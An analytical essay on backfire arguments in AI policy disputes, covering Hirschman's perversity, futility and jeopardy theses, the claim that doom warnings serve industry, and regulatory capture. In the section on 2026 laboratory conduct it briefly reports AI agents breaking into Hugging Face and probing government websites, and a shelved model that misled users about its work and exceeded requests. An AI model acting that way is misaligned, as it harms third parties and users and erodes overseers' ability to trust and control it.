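# Backfire arguments in AI policy disputes: how they are used, dismissed and tested

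## What a backfire argument is and who makes it about AI

A backfire argument is the claim that a measure increases the harm its supporters want to reduce, compared with not taking the measure. Critics of poor relief, minimum wages and universal suffrage made such arguments, and they are now common in disputes over artificial intelligence. Some opponents of AI regulation say that warnings of catastrophe feed hype about the technology, that safety rules protect the largest firms, and that American controls on chip exports built up China's chip industry. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and laboratory staff whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Critics inside and outside it similarly say that it sped up the AI race it feared.

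The measures at stake are already being discussed or tried. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) lists the ideas under discussion in the United States at the end of 2026, including mandatory testing of advanced models before release and a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American broker-dealers. The federal government has also improvised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

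Townhall's opinion column *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) is a fair example of how people argue about such measures. It makes a backfire argument about chips. The United States restricted sales to keep China from gaining ground, and China, according to the columnist, responded by developing its own capabilities and selling them around the world. The columnist also compares the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a showman's self-promotion, and suggests that Amodei favours regulation because he could shape it better than an upstart rival could. These remarks are not backfire arguments, because they concern Amodei's motives, and a self-interested warning can still make people safer.

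### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

The best-known study of backfire arguments is Albert Hirschman's *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He first presented a shortened version of its opening chapter as a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988). Hirschman, an economist, started from the sociologist T. H. Marshall's account of progress in the West, in which people won civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and the welfare state in the twentieth. He asked how opponents had argued against each advance, and kept finding the same few arguments.

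The backfire argument is what Albert Hirschman called the perversity thesis, the claim that a reform will move society in the opposite direction from the one reformers want. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy. Critics of the English Poor Laws said that relief encouraged idleness and so increased poverty, and Charles Murray made much the same point about American welfare in 1984. Hirschman's futility thesis is the claim that a reform will make only superficial changes. His jeopardy thesis is the claim that a reform may be feasible, and even desirable on its own, but will endanger an earlier and more precious gain. Opponents of a wider franchise, for example, said that it would endanger individual liberty.

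Hirschman counted a reform's effect as perverse only if it worsened the very thing the reformers set out to improve. Falling short of the goal did not qualify, nor did unexpected costs or unwelcome side effects. He also thought that perversity and futility arguments fit badly together, since a reform can hardly make matters sharply worse and have no effect, and he noted that different critics generally make the two arguments. In AI debates, the same critic may make both. The Townhall columnist who says that chip controls backfired also makes a futility claim, that no American slowdown will stop developers in China from pushing ahead. The two claims concern different policies, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader can easily mistake them for a single argument.

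Hirschman argued that perversity appeals to opponents of a reform because most of the modern public approves of reformers' stated goals, so an open attack on the goal would fail. The opponent therefore endorses the goal, "sincerely or otherwise", and attacks the means. Arguing that a reform's drawbacks outweigh its benefits is harder, since the audience has to weigh unlike things against each other. A claim of perverse effect avoids that comparison because, if it is true, the reformers themselves have a reason to drop the measure. Hirschman also suspected vanity, since the analyst of a perverse effect gets to see what ordinary people missed. In AI policy the shared goal is safety, and hardly anyone campaigns against it. A speaker who can show that a safety rule makes AI more dangerous doesn't have to say how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of growth.

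People often confuse backfire arguments with other objections to AI rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk because he says it will obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". His objection is about lost benefits, and he could make it while granting that the rules would lower the risk somewhat. William Dally, a senior vice-president of the chip designer Nvidia, made a futility argument when he told a Senate hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", in testimony that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses. Jeopardy was an argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that Governor Newsom vetoed. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* quotes a letter in which eight Democratic members of Congress told Newsom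 that they feared for the state's "innovation economy". That sentence of the letter expresses a worry about California's economy, which a reader could share while believing that the bill would prevent catastrophes.

| Claim | Targeted harm, compared with not acting | What the speaker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire (perversity) | Higher | Nothing about other values |
| Futility | About the same | Nothing about other values |
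| Excessive cost | May be lower | The costs outweigh the reduction |
| Jeopardy | May be lower | The loss of some other valued thing outweighs the reduction |

One very common argument can fall in several rows. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, calls the fear that China will overtake the United States the main argument against regulation. Suppose a rule is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. A speaker who thinks the rule would put Chinese developers in front, and that they would be less careful, is making a backfire argument. If the speaker cares mainly about American leadership, the argument is one from jeopardy. If the speaker means only that China will build the same systems anyway, it is a futility argument. Nobody can test the claim until the speaker says which harm they mean.

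### How far Hirschman's case goes

Hirschman gave equal weight to the claims that opponents of reform constantly appeal to perverse effects and that such effects are much rarer than the rhetoric suggests. His lecture supports the first claim far better than the second. He traces the argument through two centuries but expressly declines to discuss whether Burke or Murray was right, and the argument's long history does not show that it has been wrong.

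Hirschman argues that perverse effects are rare. Compulsory seat belts may cause some accidents by making some drivers less careful, but he thinks it quite unlikely that fatal accidents rise overall, so a "positive margin" remains. According to most local accounts, a 1936 land reform law in Colombia led landowners to eject the tenants it was supposed to turn into owners. Hirschman studied the historical record and concluded that these accounts had defamed the law and that it had done a variety of useful things. More generally, he argues that policy-making is repetitive and incremental, so governments have a good chance of noticing a perverse tendency and correcting it. This argument is plausible for welfare rates but weaker for a measure that a government takes only once, or for an export ban whose effect on a foreign industry takes years to appear.

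A later reassessment, *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), finds that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that they are often speculation. *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* objects to the label "reactionary", arguing that the theses describe conservatism and that reaction is distinct from it. This distinction matters little for AI policy, because Hirschman had already conceded in a footnote that reactionaries are not the only people who use these arguments. Any group out of power tends to use them against the proposals of those in power.

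Parliament acted on a backfire argument in 1834, when it sided with the English critics of poor relief and made the workhouse the only form of assistance, on terms harsh enough to deter people from asking for it. According to Hirschman, the result was so ugly that it discredited the argument for a long time. Withdrawing a measure because it might backfire also has effects, which need the same scrutiny.

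In an essay that The American Prospect published after the book, Hirschman matched each thesis with a reformist counterpart. Reformers answer perversity by saying that the situation is desperate and they must act now whatever the consequences, futility by saying that history is on their side, and jeopardy by saying that the new reform and the old one will support each other. The book ends by listing these pairs, which Resilience Alliance's *Hirschman's Rhetoric of Reaction* reproduces. Side by side, the arguments lose force, because anyone can answer a prediction of disaster from acting with a prediction of disaster from not acting.

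All three counterparts appear in AI policy. Advocates who say that only immediate regulation can avert catastrophe are arguing from a desperate predicament, and those who call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one are arguing from mutual support. The argument from the tide of history, however, is now made by the opposing side. Dally's genie remark presents the technology as inevitable, which also makes it a futility argument against those who would restrain it.

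Hirschman considered alarm the most dispensable of the reformers' arguments, and advised them to defend a policy as right and just instead of as the only escape from an imaginary disaster. That advice doesn't carry over well to AI, because for someone who fears a catastrophe, preventing it is the main case for the measure, and the two sides dispute whether the disaster is imaginary. His advice on perverse effects is more useful here. He describes a memorandum that listed every imaginable repercussion of an American proposal to withhold child support from absent fathers' wages, from work off the books to fathers moving to another state under a new identity. Hirschman thought reformers should make such lists, but being able to imagine an evasion is very weak evidence of how many people will attempt it, and at some point further searching isn't worth the effort.

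### Net effect

A backfire claim is a claim about a difference, and it helps to write the difference down:

net effect = outcome with the measure − outcome without it

The count must include every channel through which the measure acts, up to a stated date. The outcome without the measure, called the counterfactual, is what would have happened had nobody taken it. If the outcome is an amount of harm, the measure has backfired when the net effect is greater than zero.

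In an invented example, a country requires developers to test AI systems before hospitals may use them, and some hospitals avoid the delay by using untested systems from abroad. Without the law, there would have been 100 serious accidents in its third year. Testing prevents 30 of these, but the untested imports cause 8 that would not otherwise have happened. The total is 78, so the law's net effect is 78 − 100 = −22. Investigators could trace each of the 8 accidents to the law, and a newspaper could report on every victim, but the law still reduces harm. It would do so as long as the imports caused fewer than 30 accidents.

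If the country had only 60 accidents in the year before the law, when fewer hospitals used AI, an opponent could truthfully report that accidents rose to 78 after the law came in. That rise doesn't show whether the law backfired, because the right comparison is between 78 and the 100 accidents that would have happened without the law, a number analysts can only estimate.

The result also depends on which year is counted. In the first year, hospitals switch to imports at once while the testers are still learning their job. Testing prevents 5 accidents that year and the imports cause 8, a net increase of 3. A critic and a supporter can therefore disagree about whether testing backfired without either making an arithmetic error, because the critic counts only the first year and the supporter counts only the third, when testing succeeds.

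### Sincere, motivated and strategic use

People come to make backfire arguments in different ways. Some have weighed the evidence reasonably fairly and believe what they say, which is the plainest kind of sincere use. Others also believe the argument, but they searched for and weighed evidence unevenly because they wanted the conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In strategic use, a speaker makes the argument because it helps a cause, whether or not the speaker believes it. All of them may use the same words. A speaker can also be sincere while being an interested party, someone who gains money, power or standing if others believe the claim. Max von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, recognizes both sincerity and self-interest in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks that many views about AI safety are "very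 genuinely held", and also that commercial considerations matter a lot to laboratories facing cheaper rivals.

None of this settles whether a backfire claim is true, because the net-effect formula has no term for the speaker. A chip company that says export controls strengthen its Chinese competitors would profit if the government lifted them, but that does not affect how much Chinese factories produce, and the company may know the market better than its critics do. A disinterested professor can also sincerely believe a backfire claim that is false. Hirschman suspected that people often invoke perverse effects for reasons unrelated to their truth, but he took this only as a reason to doubt that the effects are as common as people say. He wrote in his American Prospect essay that he had wanted to help stem the neo-conservative tide of the 1980s, but that motive does not refute his book any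 more than Nvidia's revenue refutes Dally's testimony.

### The parties

Investors opposed to strict regulation have a political network called Leading the Future. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), an advocacy institute's guide to American AI politics, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Officials on the same side include President Trump. Phillips reports that he fears the country will be "in a very bad position" if it does not win at AI. Chip sellers such as Nvidia have sales at stake in export rules. Critics of present AI harms, such as the AI Now Institute, care most about what AI systems already do to people, for instance in hiring and policing. Frontier developers are divided, at least in their political giving. Gage records $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future, and $40 million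 from Anthropic to Public First Action, a non-profit whose network campaigns for binding rules on frontier laboratories. Amodei has also given to that network himself. Safety non-profits and their funders therefore overlap with the industry they want to regulate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that in the 2026 midterm elections Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

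Several of these parties make backfire arguments against one another. Leading the Future's backers argue, in Gage's summary, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which sides with the critics of present harms, makes a backfire argument against other critics of AI, those who engage in "criti-hype" by accepting exaggerated accounts of what AI can do and then warning about the consequences. Early drafts of a European Union ban on systems that claim to read emotions focused on mass manipulation, a danger the paper considers fanciful. Such a ban would have left people exposed to the same systems in job interviews and criminal investigations, but advocates redirected the drafting.

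People also make similar arguments against opponents of regulation. In November 2026 the former senator Mitt Romney complained, in a post quoted in KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race*, that the United States had skipped safeguards to stay ahead of China and had then sold China the chips it would need to get ahead. His complaint resembles a backfire argument but is not quite one, because he attributes the help to China to the chip sales and does not say that skipping the safeguards made China any stronger.

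## The claim that warnings of doom serve the AI industry

Many critics say that talk of catastrophe helps the companies that build AI. This becomes a backfire argument only when the critic adds that the warnings increase the danger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes such an argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who announced the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, wanted to slow the industry down but sped it up instead. In his account, they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and helped convince the White House that the nation's survival depended on the technology.

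### How critics make the case

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes a passage in which Vinsel describes critics who accept promoters' claims of enormous change but replace the benefits with risks, "as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes". He was referring to journalists and academics, including researchers who won grants to study the risks of one "emerging technology" after another.

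In 2023 executives began to sign the warnings, and critics made the charge against them too. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. In May more than 350 people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and called it bluffing, though he told the magazine that most of them meant well.

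Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google researcher, made the same case that June. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, reports that she told a Berlin audience there was "no evidence A.I. is on the brink of malevolent superintelligence". She thought talk of superintelligence drew attention away from bias, disinformation and surveillance. Mark Sullivan, a writer at Fast Company, reports that she also suggested Altman welcomed rules on theoretical, long-term risks, which Congress could not pass soon, but was much less comfortable with rules on present harms, which it could. Altman had recently threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it over-regulated AI.

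*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) presents the most systematic version of this claim, using a test from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Someone who speaks in order to reach an understanding implicitly claims that the statement is true, that they mean it and that it is right by the norms of the setting. If any of these claims fails, listeners may treat the statement as a strategic move. The paper questions the speakers' sincerity by pointing out that OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Altman called for regulation, and that Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. It concedes that some speakers probably believe what they say and that nobody can determine motives from public statements. It also disputes the truth of the warnings, arguing that the idea of a superintelligent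 machine rests on a mistaken reduction of minds to matter. This second argument is weaker, since a system could do great damage whether or not it has a mind in the philosophers' sense.

Kayser-Bril (2026) wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. He begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where American cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new strategy of talking about potential threats to make documented ones look small. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the May statement in a speech and, a few seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. Within months, by his account, she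 was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act. The sequence suggests the two may be linked, but industry lobbying or worry about European competitiveness could have led her to do this without any mention of extinction.

In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called AI companies' warnings of doom "doom trolling". He had just read Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, and asked readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick paper warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that nothing could be done while "less cautious" car makers existed. He argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't, he wrote, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of shareholders. But a developer may believe both that the danger is real and that quitting would leave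 the field to worse people. Newport mocked that defence in the Ford story but didn't show that it is false.

### Three mechanisms and their predictions

Critics usually run together three ways in which warnings might help the industry. They need separating because each predicts something different.

Warnings of doom could serve the industry as advertising. Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Undark adds that people who hear how powerful AI is will fear being left behind, and that governments will fear losing to China. If this is right, we would expect customers and investors who hear the warnings to value AI more than those who don't, and all AI sellers to gain, including those that never warn anyone. We would also expect companies to advertise dangers that come from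 ability, such as skill at hacking, and keep quiet about ordinary defects.

Newport's analogy with a Ford truck that catches fire fails because the danger doesn't make the truck any better at carrying things, so Ford would gain nothing by warning of it. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous and valuable for the same reason. That difference may also explain why the nuclear industry, as Kayser-Bril points out, always played down its catastrophic risks, since a reactor's capacity to melt down doesn't help sell its electricity.

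The distraction argument is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms. If it is right, people who hear the warnings will worry less about discrimination, deepfakes and other such harms, or legislators will do less about them. Companies will also favour rules on remote dangers while lobbying against rules that would restrict them now, which is the pattern Whittaker thought she saw in Altman.

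The remaining mechanism is competition between closed models, which a company runs itself and sells access to, and open ones, which anyone can download. Frightening accounts of AI make it seem reckless to let anyone have a copy. In a 2023 essay that Meyer quotes, Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" and protect it from start-ups and open-source rivals. If he is right, leading closed developers should support restrictions, and companies that depend on open models should oppose them.

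The distraction argument and the cartel theory are hard to reconcile, because the first assumes that warnings hold off regulation and the second that they lead to it. Both could be true if warnings block rules on present harms and encourage licences for advanced models, but critics would then have to say which rules they mean. The policy conclusions also differ, since Whittaker wants far tighter limits on the large companies and Andreessen wants everyone to build AI as fast as they can.

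### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Distraction is the mechanism researchers have tested most directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

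Hoes and Gilardi assigned one group of participants to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat, another to read about immediate harms, and a third to read about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The researchers registered the distraction hypothesis before each study, along with many others (69 in total).

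| What participants rated | Study and scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
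| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The headlines clearly worked as warnings, since they raised participants' estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted participants from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative. Nearly all are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

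One result does look like distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, with a P-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. There was no such drop in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate all of the statements instead of one picked at random. The unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely in that sample, but a slight one remains possible.

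A larger difficulty is that a participant can give every danger a nine, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one subject can't spend it on another. Two of the studies also asked participants to rank outcomes, which comes closer to a forced choice, but the article's verdict on the distraction hypothesis rests on the ratings. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with three years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which are the subject of Undark's complaint.

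### The argument in premises

The fullest examination of the institutional version is philosophical. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk (a) increases hype and investment in AI, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, (c) lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.
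2. If such talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, so the paper disputes its premises. It questions whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the paper attributes both the funding and the worry about existential risk to ChatGPT. AI executives are prominent in policy discussions, but tobacco and energy executives also became prominent while minimising risks. The paper disputes that companies steer debate towards the future, citing Google's chief executive, who called his own image generator's biased and inaccurate output "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. It also cites whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI used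 restrictive agreements to keep staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. A company that wanted to frighten the public would have little reason to do that. On legislation, the paper notes that Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger can spill over to others. They cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for groups that work on it, held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. But they allow that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might help a great deal with present harms without reducing the risk of extinction.

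Swoboda and colleagues refute the argument as they have written it. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but their reasoning can be judged on its merits. Its weakness is that a critic doesn't need to show all four effects. Showing that extinction talk had pulled legislators away from present harms would prove the point, whatever happened to investment. Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom and an American executive order that dealt with bias and fraud, while Kayser-Bril cites von der Leyen. These are anecdotes, and none of them shows how much lawmakers would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

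### The laboratories' conduct in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. According to NDTV, he left before his equity vested, which suggests he wasn't trying to raise the value of the company's shares. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies Vinsel's term to Coxon and to Evan Hubinger, a colleague who publicly backed him, but accepts that both are sincere.

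The laboratories' behaviour is better evidence about the companies than one man's resignation. But it helps show whether a company believes its warnings only where a company that believed them would act differently from one that didn't. A company that warned of danger purely to advertise could be expected to stress how capable its models are, issue warnings when it needs money, and keep selling. It would have reason to avoid volunteering faults that put customers off, giving up revenue, or letting outsiders inspect its work.

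Some AI companies have acted in ways that fit this claim well. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that in 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it, and that the only result was greater curiosity about the company. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, and gave access to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. Mythos may well have been dangerous, but restricting a release on those grounds also advertises the product's capability to buyers.

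The summer's incidents are harder to read as advertising. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, but the company deserves only partial credit for candour, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The episode did little to help OpenAI's reputation. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, Marcus (2026) still doubts that AGI is near and thinks ordinary security practice could probably have prevented the attack. He concludes that nobody should trust the company with the technology.

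OpenAI then gave up some time and probably some money. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. The Associated Press reported a further pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. Days later OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. 444's *Az Open AI biztonsági okok miatt nem meri közzétenni a Chat GPT* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the model tended to mislead users about what it was doing and to do more than they had asked without checking first. That is much closer to Newport's burning truck than to Mythos, since no customer wants an assistant that lies about its work. The sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI was still selling the previous version. Outsiders also can't easily verify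 a pause, and 444 asks whether the world should have to rely on reports from companies the public trusts so little.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, can be read either way. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* summarises the essay's three proposals: independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leader, as the cartel theory predicts.

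The companies' offer to give evaluators access counts against this claim, at least if they honour it. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with real access could expose a company that exaggerated its dangers as readily as one that hid them. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such promises are easy to make, though, and what the evaluators eventually see and publish will be much better evidence.

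Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the American housing market, thinks the episode is "self-serving". Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports his view that slowing down would protect leading American AI companies from Chinese and open-source rivals. Altman had also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment", and Burry thinks the delay strengthens the story that AI needs extraordinary precautions. But other critics find the warnings suspicious because a share sale was coming. If preparing a share sale and postponing it both count as marketing, the marketing theory doesn't predict either one, so neither is evidence for it.

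Anthropic's draft prospectus deserves little weight on either side. 24sata's *OpenAI odustaje od nove verzije ChatGPT-a, Anthropic upozorio investitore* relays a Reuters report that the document warns of "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity, and that 80 of its 261 pages cover risks while 48 cover the business. Companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and that incentive applies even to a risk as unusual as extinction.

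The shelved model, the pauses and the offer of access together make it unlikely that the laboratories are simply pretending, and many critics no longer say they are. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sell "intentional or not", and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects mainly to journalists' deference to industry insiders, both those who promote AI and those who fear it. That position is more defensible, but it drops the claim about motive and keeps only a claim about effects, which evidence of sincerity cannot settle.

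Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to Tom's Guide. If warnings of extinction advertised AI in general, Nvidia should have welcomed them, since it sells chips to almost everyone in the industry. Huang may value the publicity less than he fears the restrictions that might come with it. Either way, his opposition fits better with the theory that warnings help a few leading developers than with the theory that they help the whole industry.

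## The claim that AI rules protect the largest firms

Andreessen's warning about a cartel draws on an economic theory that long predates proposals to regulate AI. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. Stigler (1971) gave the idea its economic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, though he never used the term. He treated regulation as a product that governments supply and industries try to buy. He allowed that an industry may have regulation "thrust upon it" but thought that "as a rule" the industry acquires it and benefits from it (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

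### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese list four things Stigler thought an industry wants from government: subsidies, control over who enters the market, rules about competing or complementary products, and help in fixing prices. Firms often prefer entry barriers to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with newcomers. Exempting existing firms from a new requirement also helps them, since only newcomers then pay to comply. Each voter loses too little from such rules to study them, while a few firms with a lot at stake can organise, donate and lobby.

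Stigler's evidence was much weaker than his thesis. He found that in the 1930s American states with shorter rail hauls set stricter weight limits on trucks, and he inferred that railways were protecting the routes on which trucks competed with them. But states with long hauls may have had fewer people, and so less reason to worry about heavy trucks. He also found that larger occupations tended to get state licensing earlier, but he called this result "not robust". Later in the 1970s, the United States began deregulating airlines and trucking, and passed environmental and consumer laws that industry had opposed. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler also assumed an industry's interests conflict with the public's, though a rule can serve both.

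Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how an industry can win protection that voters would refuse if it asked openly. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to rescue businesses from costly rules, but found that their representatives sometimes wanted to keep them. He named his theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when legal sellers are closed. In a later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory doesn't require the Baptists to be insincere or mistaken. A Sunday closing law that reduces drinking hasn't backfired, even if it also enriches bootleggers.

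### The charge against AI companies

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, though he also asked it to spare smaller companies and open-source developers. Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published three weeks later, used Yandle's terms to cast executives who wanted such barriers as the bootleggers. That October Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group who now invests in AI start-ups, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Around the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was giving its models away, so it stood to lose from limits on open release.

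LeCun added that if their warnings succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe. This makes his claim a backfire argument and not just a complaint about lost business. To support it, he has to explain why AI is more dangerous when a few companies control it than when many do. That isn't obvious, because a few companies may abuse their power but are easier to inspect than a thousand.

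David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. He was replying to Jack Clark, one of its founders, who had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

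Clark answered that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and persuaded it that a federal standard mattered. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, set a revenue threshold of $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups when it sells to tens of thousands of them. This last argument is weaker, because a company could want more start-ups as customers building apps on its model but fewer as rivals training their own.

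Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Albergotti (2025), who had no such stake, drew on long experience of corporate claims to conclude in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He may well be right, but on Yandle's theory their sincerity answers only part of the charge, because Anthropic could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger, worried about catastrophe and also better off under the rules it recommends.

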